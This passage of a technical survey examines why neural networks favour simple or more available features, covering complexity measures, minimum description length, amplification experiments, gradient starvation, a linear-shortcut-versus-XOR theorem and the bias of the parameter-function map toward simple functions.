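$$\text{Complexity}(f) = \frac{M_d}{\sum_{k=0}^{d} M_k}\cdot d,$$

where $M_k$ is the magnitude of the $k$-th derivative and $d$ is the order of the highest one. A constant function has $d = 0$ and is the simplest.

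Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, use the number of directions in the input space that a trained network depends on. Let $P$ be a projection that keeps $k$ directions out of $d$, with $k$ much smaller than $d$, and let $P_\perp$ keep all the others. A network $f$ shows their kind of simplicity bias if two things hold. First, for any two inputs $x^{(1)}$ and $x^{(2)}$,

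$$f\big(Px^{(1)} + P_\perp x^{(2)}\big) \approx f\big(x^{(1)}\big),$$

so replacing everything outside the $k$ directions with values from another input makes almost no difference. Second, a separate network trained only on $P_\perp x$ reaches high accuracy. Without this second condition, the network might have ignored the other directions simply because they were useless.

Counting directions gives a different result for slabs than counting linear pieces. A 5-slab coordinate is a single direction, just like a linear coordinate, so a network that used only the slab would be as low-dimensional as one that used only the linear coordinate. By the piece count, the slab is four times as complex. Networks end up using the linear coordinate, so the number of directions can't determine which of these two features they use.

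Morwani and colleagues' theorem supports this. It covers any dataset in which the coordinates are independent once the label is known, one coordinate separates the classes with a single cut, and the others are not linearly separable but together can classify the data perfectly. The network is infinitely wide, with one hidden layer, and its initial weights are on a scale that allows it to learn new features. If training converges and some technical conditions hold, the final network consists of two kinds of hidden unit, both of which respond only to the linearly separable coordinate. The theorem allows any number of nonlinear coordinates, so it is more general than Shah and colleagues' theorem, which had one slab, but it describes the end of an idealized training process and not how long training takes to get there.

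Researchers can apply the projection measure to real data without first deciding what the features are. Morwani and colleagues took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, which turns each image into 2,048 numbers, and trained a small network on those numbers. They then kept each image's components along only a few directions and swapped the rest between images.

| Dataset | Directions kept | Accuracy on normal inputs | Accuracy with all other directions swapped |
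|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette, two classes | 1 | 93.1% | 89.9% |
| Imagenette, ten classes | 10 | 79.5% | 75.9% |
| Waterbirds | 3 | 91.9% | 91.5% |
| Digits stacked on photographs | 1 | 99.7% | 94.2% |

In the two-class version of Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, swapping the one kept direction reduced accuracy to 49.5 per cent, which is chance. New networks trained on the discarded directions also did well. But the original network was only approximately independent of those directions. Swapping them mostly left the predicted class the same but changed the output scores by 25 to 39 per cent of their size. The directions also lie in ResNet-50's feature space, and a single one may correspond to something quite intricate in the pixels.

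### Measures that depend on the network

How well a feature can be linearly decoded from an untrained network depends on the architecture and the layer. Hermann and Lampinen trained decoders on images of large letters built out of small copies of other letters, where the large letter is the shape and the small one the texture. Using the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, the decoders identified both shape and texture with over 60 per cent accuracy, against a chance level of 4.3 per cent. Accuracy fell with each later layer of AlexNet, and was about 25 per cent with an untrained ResNet-50. Only the ranking of colour, shape and texture by decodability stayed the same across layers and architectures, and Hermann and Lampinen used this ranking to explain which feature training favours.

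The smallest-network measure is meant to approximate Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. Scimeca and colleagues define the complexity of a feature as

$$K(p_{Y|X}) = \min_{\mathcal{L}(f;X,Y)<\delta} K(f),$$

the complexity of the simplest model $f$ that fits the feature's labels with a loss below some small $\delta$. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so they counted parameters instead and searched only among ResNet20s of different widths. They also had to find each model by training it. When none of their networks could fit the orientation labels, the reason could have been that no network of that size can represent orientation, or that one can and training did not find it. So the measure already includes some information about how easy a feature is to learn.

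A parity feature can have a short description and still take gradient descent extremely long to learn. In Paren's parity features, a hidden half of the $d$ input bits determines the label, so describing the feature only requires specifying which half. For $d = 6$ there are 20 possibilities, which takes about 4.3 bits, and for $d = 12$ there are 924, which takes about 9.9 bits. The longer parity therefore needs fewer than six extra bits to describe. But Paren cites earlier work in which the number of training steps grew roughly as the number of input bits raised to a power proportional to $k$, the number of bits that determine the label.

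The same parity can also be harder for one architecture than for another. In Paren's experiments, Transformers handled noisy features better than fully connected networks did, but had trouble with long parities even with a lot of data. Fully connected networks kept improving on long parities as the data grew. The Transformer had about 35 times as many parameters, and the training settings also differed, so architecture may not fully explain these results. Still, it would be hard to assign each parity a single simplicity score that fits both kinds of network.

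### Bits for the model and bits for the labels

Marty and colleagues combine description length with the amount of data. Suppose that you want to send someone the labels of $N$ images, and that they already have the images. You could send every label, at a cost of one bit each if there are two equally common classes. Or you could first send a rule for predicting the labels and then send only what the rule leaves uncertain. If the rule is a model $p$ that assigns probabilities to labels, the total cost in bits is

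$$\mathcal{J}(p,\mathcal{D}_N) = L(p) + \sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}_N} -\log_2 p(y\mid x).$$

The principle of *minimum description length* is to pick the model that minimizes the sum of two lengths. The first is the length of the model's description, which is counted once. The second is the length of the code needed to specify the labels given the model, which grows with every example.

With little data the first term dominates, so a cheap and mediocre model wins. With more data, a better model eventually pays for itself. If a simple model costs $L_1$ bits and then $c_1$ bits per label on average, and a complex one costs $L_2$ and $c_2$, the two totals are equal at

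$$N^* = \frac{L_2 - L_1}{c_1 - c_2}.$$

As an illustration, a simple rule might take 100 bits to describe and leave 0.2 bits of uncertainty per label, while a complex rule takes 900 bits and leaves none. The complex rule gives the shorter total description once there are more than $800/0.2 = 4{,}000$ examples.

If two features are exactly equally predictive and a model can use either equally well, then $c_1 = c_2$ and the model keeps using the simpler feature however much data there is.

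To test the theory, Marty and colleagues needed a value for $L(p)$. They estimated it from how fast a network learns. First they made a dataset in which only one feature was informative, by randomly shuffling all the others. They then imagined sending the labels one after another, each time using a network trained on the labels already sent. Early on, the network predicts badly and the labels are expensive. Later the cost per label settles at the level of the final model, $p_N$. The extra bits paid along the way give the description length of that model:

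$$L(p_N) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(-\log_2 p_i(y_i\mid x_i) + \log_2 p_N(y_i\mid x_i)\big).$$

A feature's complexity can be measured by plotting the loss per label as a network trains on more examples, then taking the area between this learning curve and its final level. A feature is simple if the network needs few examples to learn it. Researchers who used this measure retrained the network only at dataset sizes that grew exponentially, because retraining after every example would have taken far too long. They also counted half-learned models as candidates, such as a network that had learned some of the digits' rough geometry but not all the varieties of handwriting.

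Their benchmark uses handwritten digits, and the task is to say whether the digit is below 5. Each image contains three features:

- The shape of the digit determines the label, apart from any noise the experimenters add. This is the core feature.
- The digit is red or green. Each image belongs to one of two "environments", and the link between colour and label in one is the reverse of the link in the other.
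- A watermark fills the rightmost column of pixels with a black-and-white pattern. Each environment has its own bank of patterns, so a network that has memorized the patterns can tell which environment an image comes from.

In the first scenario there was no watermark, and three quarters of the images came from one environment. Colour alone therefore predicted 75 per cent of the labels, leaving about 0.81 bits of uncertainty per label, while shape predicted all of them. The theory predicts that networks will use colour when there is little data and switch to shape when there is more. In the second scenario, the environments were equally common, so colour alone was useless, and the experimenters flipped 15 per cent of the labels, so shape was only 85 per cent predictive. The watermark identified the environment, and combining it with colour gave the label exactly, but this required the network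 to memorize 100 patterns, 50 for each environment. The theory predicts that networks will use shape at intermediate dataset sizes and switch to the watermark when there is a lot of data.

Networks trained on the full images behaved as predicted in both scenarios. Marty and colleagues then varied how predictive the features were and the number of watermark patterns. For each version, they compared the predicted switch point with the dataset size at which shuffling one feature began to hurt accuracy more than shuffling the other. The predicted and observed values were close to equal, with a correlation of 0.976. Networks switched to shape at a smaller dataset size when colour was less predictive, and switched away from shape at a larger dataset size when there were more watermark patterns.

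This is the most precise test of any of the measures, but it has limits. The networks were small, with two hidden layers, because the estimate requires so much retraining. Each candidate model used only one feature, whereas the trained networks shifted gradually from one feature to the other and used some of both in between. The correlation also doesn't directly test the theory when the features are equally predictive, because a switch point exists only when one is more predictive than the other.

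In the second scenario, the usual advice to collect more data also held only up to a point. More data first moved the networks from a shortcut to the core feature, then to a complicated rule that would fail in a new environment. Marty and colleagues conclude that limiting the data can sometimes protect a network from such rules. Paren found that more data can also hurt when the number of training steps is fixed, because adding distinct examples slowed a Transformer's training so much that its final accuracy fell. The effect was weaker when the number of steps grew with the data, so it reflects a lack of training time rather than a preference for the simpler rule.

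### Making a feature more available

Hermann and colleagues varied availability directly while keeping predictivity fixed. In their synthetic data, each example has a shortcut value $z_s$ and a core value $z_c$. Both are centred on a positive number in one class and on its negative in the other, with some random spread, and the sign of each value predicts the label. The network sees neither value directly. It receives a list of 100 numbers,

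$$x = \alpha_s w_s z_s + \alpha_c w_c z_c,$$

where $w_s$ and $w_c$ are random directions. The factor $\alpha$ is the *amplification*. Raising $\alpha_s$ makes the shortcut a larger part of the input, but the sign of $z_s$ stays the same, so its predictivity does too. A second manipulation, *nesting*, passes a feature through one or more layers of a random network before adding it to the input, so the trained network has to undo more steps to recover it.

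Unlike in the diagonal datasets, the two features here sometimes disagree. Each is right 90 per cent of the time, so the best classifier uses both. Hermann and colleagues therefore measured a network's reliance on the shortcut, subtracted the reliance of a statistically optimal classifier, and called the difference *shortcut bias*. It is zero for a network that relies on each feature as much as the optimal classifier does.

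Networks preferred the amplified feature when the two were equally predictive, and with enough amplification they preferred it even when it was less predictive. They also preferred a feature with little nesting to a deeply nested one. Deeper networks had more shortcut bias than shallow ones, and networks with nonlinear activation functions had more than linear networks, whose output is a weighted sum of the inputs.

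A theoretical analysis of networks with one hidden layer gave the same contrast. It uses the *neural tangent kernel*, which describes how a training step on one input changes the output for another, and from which the training of very wide networks can be predicted. Hermann and colleagues asked how sensitive the learned function is to rescaling each feature. In a linear network the sensitivities to the two features are always equal, whatever the amplification. In a network with ReLU activations, which replace negative numbers with zero, the difference between them has the same sign as

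$$a_1^2\mu_1^2 - a_2^2\mu_2^2,$$

where $a_i$ is the amplification of feature $i$ and $\mu_i$ is the distance of its class centres from zero. A larger $\mu_i$ means higher predictivity. If the features are equally predictive, $\mu_1 = \mu_2$ and the network is more sensitive to the amplified one. The formula also gives an exchange rate. A predictivity of 90 per cent corresponds to $\mu \approx 1.28$ and 80 per cent to $\mu \approx 0.84$, so the weaker feature gets the upper hand once its amplification is more than about 1.5 times that of the stronger one.

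The result gives the direction of the bias but says little about its size. The difference first appears in the ninth derivative of their measure, and the first eight are identical for both features. The analysis also assumes that the examples in each class lie close together and replaces the ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, question the first assumption because real data are widely scattered. They studied linear networks on data that form clusters, where most of the examples belong to clusters with the shortcut. If the clusters are perpendicular to one another, the weight on cluster $k$ has the size

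$$|w_k| = \frac{\pi_k\|\mu_k\|}{\sigma^2 + \pi_k\|\mu_k\|^2},$$

where $\pi_k$ is the cluster's share of the examples, $\mu_k$ is its centre and $\sigma^2$ is the average spread. With no spread, $\pi_k$ cancels out and common clusters get no more weight than rare ones. But with $\sigma^2 = 1$ and centres at distance 1, a cluster with 80 per cent of the examples gets a weight of 0.44 and one with 20 per cent gets 0.17. So linear networks can also favour shortcuts. The cause here is how many examples contain the shortcut, not amplification, so this doesn't contradict Hermann and colleagues' theorem. It does rule out the broader reading that shortcut learning requires a nonlinear network.

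Hermann and colleagues then used images that each contained a circle and a square, with the colour of each shape carrying one of the features. They varied the circle's area from one to five times the original. When the two features were equally predictive, a ResNet-18 relied more on the circle's colour as the circle grew. At four times the original area, the network was biased towards the circle's colour even when it was the less predictive feature.

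The background of a photograph usually covers more of the image than the object in front, which might explain why networks use it so much. To test this, Hermann and colleagues trained networks on Waterbirds images in which the bird predicted the label 99 per cent of the time, and varied how well the background predicted it. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds in the "wrong" setting fell much more than it would have for an optimal classifier. That accuracy improved when they made the bird larger, blanked out parts of the background, turned the background grey or added noise to it. They found similar effects when they trained only the final layer of a network pretrained on ImageNet.

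### Whether a larger object is simpler

The rule "classify by the colour of the circle" takes no more words to state when the circle grows, and in the synthetic version an amplified feature still needs one cut and one direction. By those standards, the two features were equally simple, but the network still relied more on one of them.

Other measures do change when a feature is amplified. In the derivative measure, if a feature is $\alpha$ times larger in the input, the function that reads it can be stretched by the same factor, which divides its $k$-th derivative by $\alpha^k$. This lowers the complexity, and the highest derivatives shrink the most. Marty and colleagues' estimate would probably fall as well, since a network should need fewer examples to learn to detect a large coloured circle than a small one. There is some reason to call this simplicity, because a network can respond to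 a strong signal with smaller weights than it needs for a weak one.

But this is a very loose use of "simple". Measuring the inputs in different units would change the feature's complexity without changing how the feature relates to the label. It seems better to call a larger object more available and to keep "simple" for properties of the rule. "Simplicity bias" is then too narrow a name for what these experiments found, because networks favour features that are easy to extract, and a simple rule is only one of the things that can make a feature easy to extract.

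### Is the claim circular?

If "simple" means "learned quickly by this network", the claim that networks prefer simple features starts to look empty, because it would only mean that networks learn first the features they learn quickly. Critics of Darwin have long made the same complaint about "survival of the fittest".

Availability is especially exposed to this objection. Hermann and colleagues introduce it as whatever makes a network more likely to use a feature than statistics alone would predict. In the first Waterbirds experiment, they inferred from networks' overuse of backgrounds that backgrounds are more available, so availability can't also explain the overuse. The later manipulations avoid this problem because the experimenters decided in advance to shrink the background or turn it grey, and could have found that doing so made no difference.

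Another, more general reply is to measure each feature alone and use the result to predict what happens when features compete. *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (2019) is an early example. Networks needed by far the most passes through the data to learn a high-level cue made of symbols, and fewer than 100 to learn any of the others. When the symbols and a low-level cue were equally present, the networks favoured the low-level cue. The study offered the difference in learning speed only as a possible explanation after the fact. Hermann and Lampinen measured features before training, and Scimeca and colleagues measured them in networks that learned one feature at a time. Marty and colleagues went furthest, using learning curves for single features to predict the dataset size at which a network trained on all of them would switch features.

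These predictions could have been wrong, so the claim behind them is not a tautology. Two features might share intermediate steps, so that learning one makes the other easier, and then their separate learning speeds would be a poor guide. Some predictions did fail in part. Scimeca and colleagues' complexity measure puts size before shape, but the two features' basins of attraction had the opposite order.

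However, this reply doesn't explain why colour is easier to learn than shape. When the same kind of network supplies both the measurement and the outcome, a successful prediction shows only that ease of learning carries over from the single feature to the competition. The number of linear pieces doesn't depend on any network, so it comes closer to an explanation, but it works only for toy data. Marty and colleagues acknowledge that in their framework a model's description length depends on what the learning algorithm already contains, and that pretraining can shorten the description of a complex feature.

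### Texture as a hard case

Networks rely more on shape than texture in Hermann and Lampinen's synthetic images, but networks trained on ImageNet rely more on texture. These results would be a problem for simplicity bias if texture had one fixed level of simplicity.

The two textures differ in how much of the image they cover, though. Hermann and Lampinen applied texture only to the object, and designed the patterns so that a region of at most 10 by 10 pixels was enough to tell them apart. The shapes filled a square of 128 by 128 pixels. In a photograph, fur or grass can cover most of the frame. Hermann and colleagues suggest that texture influences networks because it covers such a large area, and they cite a supporting experiment by Tartaglini and colleagues. Its test images combined the shape of one class with the texture of another, and the texture also filled the background. As the experimenters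 faded the background texture, the networks increasingly classified by shape.

Another proposal on Paren's list, that low-frequency features are the simple ones, fits the evidence less well. Fine texture consists largely of high spatial frequencies. When Hermann and colleagues removed the high frequencies from the Waterbirds backgrounds, networks relied on the backgrounds less. This suggests that fine detail can make a feature easier for a network to use, though the test isn't clean because blurring also destroys information.

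Hermann and Lampinen could make shape and texture equally predictive in their synthetic datasets, but they point out that nobody knows or controls how well each predicts the label in ImageNet. A cat's fur looks much the same whether the cat is asleep or jumping, but its outline changes a lot. Networks trained on ImageNet may therefore rely on texture partly because it predicts the label better, which has nothing to do with simplicity. To test this, experimenters would have to measure how quickly and accurately networks learn the ImageNet classes from texture alone and from shape alone.

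## How gradient descent settles on one feature

When two features predict the labels equally well, a network tends to use the one it learns faster when trained on each separately. A linear classifier with two inputs shows most of the mechanism that turns this difference in speed into near-total reliance on one feature.

### Two features with strengths 3 and 1

Suppose each training example consists of two numbers, which are 3 and 1 in class 1 and −3 and −1 in class 2. With $y = +1$ for class 1 and $y = -1$ for class 2, the input is $x = (3y,\, y)$. The sign of either number gives the label, so the two features are equally predictive. They differ only in strength, which Hermann and colleagues changed when they amplified a feature.

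The classifier computes the score $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and picks class 1 if the score is positive. Multiplying the score by the label gives

$$m = 3w_1 + w_2,$$

which shows how far the score lies on the correct side of zero. In this section, "margin" means this number and not a distance in the input space. The logistic loss, a common choice for classification, is $\log(1+e^{-m})$. It falls towards zero as the margin grows but never reaches it. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to

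$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_1} = \frac{3}{1+e^{m}}, \qquad -\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_2} = \frac{1}{1+e^{m}}.$$

The two expressions differ only by the factor of 3, so every update raises the weights in the ratio 3 to 1. With a learning rate of 0.1 and both weights starting at zero, the first update adds 0.15 and 0.05, and the next adds about 0.113 and 0.038. The weights are therefore always $3c$ and $c$, where $c$ grows with each update. The stronger feature contributes $3 \times 3c = 9c$ to the score and the weaker one contributes $c$. The ratio of contributions is 9 to 1 because a stronger feature's weight grows faster and each unit of that weight also moves the score further.

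A conflict test uses an input such as $(3, -1)$. Its score is $9c - c = 8c$, which is positive, so the classifier follows the stronger feature. This is true after every update.

The loss alone doesn't explain this. Weights of 5/3 and 0 use only the stronger feature, and weights of 0 and 5 use only the weaker one, but both pairs give a margin of 5 and so the same loss. Gradient descent starting from zero reaches that margin with weights of 1.5 and 0.5. Equally predictive features can therefore have different gradients, because each gradient depends on how much the loss falls when that feature's weight moves a little.

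The starting weights also affect which feature contributes more. Every update adds a multiple of $(3, 1)$ to the weights, so $w_1 - 3w_2$ never changes during training. If the weaker feature starts with a weight above about 2.2 and the stronger one starts at zero, the weaker one still contributes more when the margin reaches 5. If the weaker feature starts with a smaller positive weight, the stronger one overtakes it before then.

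The ratio of 9 to 1 is mild compared with the results for neural networks, partly because a network has several layers, so a feature's contribution depends on a product of weights. Suppose each feature passes through two weights in a row, and all four weights start at 0.01. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight in its pair, so growth compounds. With very small steps, the stronger feature's weights grow by a factor of $e^{3G}$ and the weaker one's by $e^{G}$, where $G$ increases during training and is the same for both. By the time the margin reaches 5, the stronger feature's weights have grown about 129-fold and the weaker one's about 5-fold, so the ratio of their contributions is roughly 2,000 to 1.

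If the two strengths are equal, both pairs of weights grow by the same factor, and the feature that started with larger weights keeps its proportional lead. This fits Shah and colleagues' finding that the starting weights determined the outcome when all coordinates were equally simple.

### What changes when the features are noisy

If each feature has the wrong sign in 10 per cent of examples, independently of the other, the features disagree in 18 per cent and are both wrong in 1 per cent. The classes then overlap, so no choice of weights classifies every example correctly, and the loss has a single minimum at finite weights.

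At the minimum, a feature that is right 90 per cent of the time adds $\log(0.9/0.1) \approx 2.2$ to the score for the class it indicates. This requires a weight of about 0.73 on the stronger feature and about 2.2 on the weaker one. When the two features disagree, their contributions cancel and the score is zero. Raising the stronger feature's strength from 3 to 30 would lower its optimal weight to about 0.073 and leave every prediction the same. Rescaling a feature doesn't change which functions the classifier can compute, so if the optimum is unique, it can't change which function is best. This is consistent with Hermann and colleagues' result that linear networks lack the availability bias.

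However, this describes only the end of training. The first update from zero still gives contributions of 9 to 1, and the weaker feature catches up only if training runs long enough. A large network may also never meet the argument's assumptions. If it can memorize the examples that a feature gets wrong, as Shah and colleagues' networks seem to have done with the blurred linear coordinate, then its scores no longer overlap on the training set and nothing forces it towards a unique optimum.

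Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, worked out when a shortcut that is sometimes wrong still gets ahead early in training. The shortcut has strength $\beta^s$ and agrees with the label in a fraction $\alpha$ of the examples, and the core feature has strength $\beta^c$. Very wide networks learn the shortcut faster at first if

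$$\beta^s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta^c.$$

When $\alpha = 0.75$, the shortcut has to be more than twice as strong as the core feature. At $\alpha = 0.95$, about 1.11 times as strong is enough, and when the two features are equally predictive, any advantage in strength is enough. The theorem covers only an initial period of unspecified length, during which the network's expected margin is negative on examples where the shortcut is wrong. Fazla and Hashemi avoid strictly defining strength, so the condition is hard to check on photographs. However, they trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and recorded its outputs for landbirds on land backgrounds. The outputs for the background alone converged much faster than those for the bird alone.

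### Gradient starvation

Both gradients in the linear example contain the factor $1/(1+e^m)$, where $m$ is the margin. This factor measures how much error is left to correct. It is 0.5 at the start of training, 0.27 at a margin of 1, and about 0.007 at a margin of 5. Once the stronger feature has produced a large margin, the weaker feature's weight almost stops growing, even though the classifier has hardly used it. At a margin of 5, the weaker feature contributes only 0.5, whereas it would have to contribute all 5 if it were the only feature.

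*Gradient starvation* is the name for this effect. It comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which used it for differences in frequency: features that appear in most examples of a class use up the gradient and slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, extended the idea to differences in strength. By their definition, feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if making $i$ stronger lowers the trained network's response to $j$:

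$$\frac{dz_j^*}{d(s_i^2)} < 0,$$

where $s_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $z_j^*$ is the response to feature $j$ at the end of training. The linear example behaves in a similar way. If the stronger feature's strength drops from 3 to 1, the other feature's contribution at a margin of 5 rises from 0.5 to 2.5.

Pezeshki and colleagues proved that starvation occurs between two features of unequal strength in a very wide network with two classes and a small penalty on large weights. But their features are directions in a matrix that describes how the network's outputs respond to its weights, and may not match anything a person would call a colour or a shape. The proof also assumes that the two features mostly belong to different examples and overlap only slightly, which is nearly the opposite of an exact tie. In the linear example, the two tied inputs would count as a single feature under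 their definition, because they always move the output together.

Pezeshki and colleagues showed the effect more directly in a small experiment. They trained a network with 500 hidden units on points in a plane, arranged in two curved clusters. In one version, no straight line separated the clusters, and the network learned a curved boundary that used both axes. They then shifted the points slightly, so that horizontal position alone was just enough to separate the clusters. The network learned to use only the horizontal axis, and its boundary ran very close to the data. Longer training did not produce a curved boundary, and neither did several standard regularization methods or a different optimizer.

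If starvation is the cause, keeping the network from becoming too confident should help it learn the neglected feature. Pezeshki and colleagues tested this by penalising large network outputs, a method they call spectral decoupling. In one test, networks had to classify coloured handwritten digits as 0 to 4 or 5 to 9. The experimenters flipped a quarter of the labels, so shape was only 75 per cent predictive. Colour agreed with the label in 80 to 90 per cent of the training images but only 10 per cent of the test images. On the test images, an ordinary network scored 23.7 per cent and a network with the penalty scored 68.4 per cent, compared with 73.0 per cent for a network trained on grey images.

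The network with the penalty had still learned the colour. On blank images that carried only colour, both networks got 9.4 per cent right, which means both followed the colour almost every time. But the colour-based predictions of the network with the penalty were less confident, so when a digit was present, its shape could outweigh the colour. This fits the starvation account well, although the experimenters tuned the penalty using the test images, so the improvement is probably overstated. On the CelebA photographs, a variant of the penalty raised accuracy on blond men, the rarest group, from about 40 to 83 per cent.

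In the linear example, the penalty would change only the final margin. Its gradient also points along $(3, 1)$, so the contributions would stay at 9 to 1. Starvation explains why a feature that has fallen behind stays behind, but not how the other feature first got ahead.

Pezeshki and colleagues imagine a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network can fit the book by learning chess or by learning to follow the arrows. Once it follows the arrows, it has almost no error left from which to learn chess, even though the book contains everything it would need. In their view, the problem is that the network doesn't also learn chess, since learning the arrows does no harm in itself.

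### A linear shortcut against XOR

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) follows the competition between features through a whole training run. The harder feature in its theorem is a core feature that combines two inputs, rather than the slab in Shah and colleagues' theorem.

Each input is a list of $d$ numbers, each $+1$ or $-1$. The label is $y = -x_1x_2$, so the class depends on whether the first two numbers differ. This is XOR, the same kind of rule as Hermann and Lampinen's difficult feature. The third number, $x_3$, is the shortcut, and it equals the label except in a fraction $\lambda$ of the examples, which form the minority group. All the other numbers are noise. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units. Each unit has a list of input weights and one output weight $a$, whose sign determines which class the unit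 moves the output toward. The weights start at a small overall size $\theta$, and training uses fresh examples at every step.

The weights begin with random signs, so about half of the units that support class 1 have a negative weight on $x_3$ and respond more to the wrong value of the shortcut. In the very short first phase, the gradient shrinks the misaligned weights to zero and then grows them with the opposite sign. By the end of the phase, every unit's weight on the shortcut has the same sign as its output weight.

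Exponential growth follows. Up to constant factors, each step with learning rate $h$ changes the size of the shortcut weight $w_{sp}$ by

$$\Delta |w_{sp}| \approx h\,\big(|w_{sp}| + \theta\big).$$

The XOR weights also grow in proportion to their size, and nothing is suppressing them yet. But the term that starts their growth is smaller than the shortcut's, $\theta$, by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$, or roughly a hundred when $d = 10{,}000$, ignoring logarithmic factors. By the end of this phase, the sign of the network's output is almost always the sign of $x_3$. The shortcut takes over before any starvation has occurred because a linear feature pushes each unit in a useful direction from the first step, and XOR hardly does.

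The last phase takes up most of the training run. If $\bar\gamma$ is the typical margin on examples that the shortcut gets right, the shortcut weight now changes by about

$$\Delta w_{sp} \approx h\,w_{sp}\left(\frac{1}{1+e^{\bar\gamma}} - \lambda\right).$$

The fraction is the same shrinking factor as in the linear example. It slows the shortcut's growth, but it hinders XOR more, because the XOR weights are still tiny and the bound on their growth contains a factor of $e^{-\bar\gamma}$. The shortcut gives the minority examples a margin of about $-\bar\gamma$, so their errors stay large, but there are too few of them to reverse the trend.

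As $d$ grows, accuracy at the end of training approaches 100 per cent on the majority group and zero on the minority group. By then the network has trained on about as many examples as it would need to learn XOR if the shortcut were absent. XOR is also slightly more predictive than the shortcut, because it always gives the correct label.

The theorem assumes a very strong correlation. The minority share $\lambda$ must be much smaller than $1/\log d$, so it must shrink to zero as the inputs get longer. The result is relevant here because this is close to an exact tie, but many real datasets have a fixed share of exceptions. With a fixed share, the shortcut stops growing when $1/(1+e^{\bar\gamma})$ in the last formula falls to $\lambda$, and XOR may then catch up. The shortcut stops at a margin of about 2.2 if one example in ten is an exception and about 4.6 if one in a hundred is.

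For a constant $\lambda$, LaBonte and Muthukumar offer only simulations and an idealized analysis of a single unit. In simulations with $d = 100$ and enough exceptions, the shortcut weights rose and then fell, and several units picked up XOR around step 500. The network split into separate groups of units, some for XOR and some for the shortcut, and it never fully lost the shortcut. In the idealized analysis, the XOR weight overtakes the shortcut weight after a time

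$$\tau^* = \frac{\log\!\big(\sqrt{\gamma^*}/w_0\big)}{2\lambda(1-\lambda)\gamma^*}, \qquad \gamma^* = \log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda},$$

where $w_0$ is the size of the XOR weight at the start. With $w_0 = 0.01$, going from one exception in ten to one in a hundred makes the wait about five times as long, and one in a thousand makes it about 32 times as long. As the exceptions disappear, the time grows without limit. This may be part of the reason why Kirichenko and colleagues' networks encoded the lower half of stacked images so much better once a few images broke the tie.

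### Simple functions may be more abundant

In a rival explanation, gradient descent matters much less. Perhaps most weight settings that fit the data compute simple functions, so almost any method of fitting the data would produce a simple function.

In the linear example, we can draw the two weights at random instead of training them, with every direction equally likely, and keep only the pairs that classify the training data correctly. About 80 per cent of these pairs follow the stronger feature in a conflict test, because the weaker feature needs a much larger weight to override it. If the features are equally strong, the figure is 50 per cent.

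Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, made this argument for neural networks. The *parameter-function map* takes each setting of the weights to the function that the network then computes. Many settings give the same function, so each function $f$ has a probability $P(f)$ of turning up when the weights are random. A result from algorithmic information theory, the study of description length, limits this probability:

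$$P(f) \le 2^{-a\tilde{K}(f) + b}.$$

Here $\tilde{K}(f)$ is an estimate of the Kolmogorov complexity of $f$, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the map but not on the function. If $a = 1$, each extra bit of complexity halves the bound, so 20 extra bits lower it about a millionfold. The bound applies when the map's description is short compared with those of the functions it produces, and when many settings lead to the same function. It is only an upper bound, so a complex function can't be common, but a simple one may still be rare. Valle Pérez and colleagues also point out that the theory predicts the form a map's bias takes if there is one, but doesn't prove that the map is biased.

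To test whether networks have this bias, they took a small network with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. There are 128 possible inputs and $2^{128}$, or about $3 \times 10^{38}$, possible functions, nearly all of which the network can compute. They sampled up to ten billion random weight settings and counted how often each function appeared. The frequencies followed a regular curve, which they extended to estimate that $P(f)$ varies over 39 orders of magnitude. All the common functions were simple, measured by how much a standard compression method could shorten their lists of outputs.

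This concerns random weights. To apply it to training, they also had to assume that stochastic gradient descent "samples the zero-error region close to uniformly". They tested this on the same small network by comparing how often training found each function with how often approximate random sampling would. The two frequencies agreed closely, with some scatter. But the comparison used two variants of stochastic gradient descent, because the plain version failed to fit the data in this task. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) repeated the comparison for a range of standard networks and datasets. It found a close correlation and concluded that gradient descent is not the primary source of inductive bias, though it also found smaller differences that depend on the optimizer.

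In this early work, nobody could vary the bias to see what difference it made. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) found a way to do so in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. In networks with the tanh activation function, a wider spread of random weights weakens the bias towards simple functions. They trained ten-layer networks with spreads of 1 and 8, again with seven yes-or-no inputs, on 64 of the 128 possible input combinations. When the target function was simple, the network with the weaker bias made many more mistakes on the other 64. When the target was very complex, both networks did badly.

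Even the weaker bias made the simplest functions about $10^{25}$ times as likely as the average function. This wasn't enough because complex functions are so numerous. The number of functions with complexity $K$ grows as $2^K$, so a bias of $2^{-K}$ cancels the growth and gives every level of complexity about the same total probability. With a bias of $2^{-0.9K}$, a level 100 bits more complex than another would have about 1,000 times its total probability.

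Mingard and colleagues then predicted the complexity of the functions that training would find. They multiplied the probability of each complexity level under random weights by the chance that a function at that level fits the training data. The predictions matched the trained networks well across different targets and amounts of data. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, where they couldn't calculate them, a wider spread of weights also led to more errors.

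However, the spread of the random initial weights also determines where training starts. A network that starts from a complicated function may keep some of that complexity because gradient descent doesn't move it far enough, regardless of how many simple or complicated solutions exist. So the experiment shows that the initial bias affects the result, but it doesn't cleanly separate the effect of the number of solutions of each kind from the effect of the path training takes. Mingard and colleagues limit their claim to why networks generalize at all, and allow that gradient descent may add its own biases, especially by learning new features.

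For an exact tie, the abundance explanation gives a very simple prediction. The colour rule and the shape rule fit the training data equally well, so the data multiply both probabilities by the same amount. The ratio between them stays what it was under random weights:

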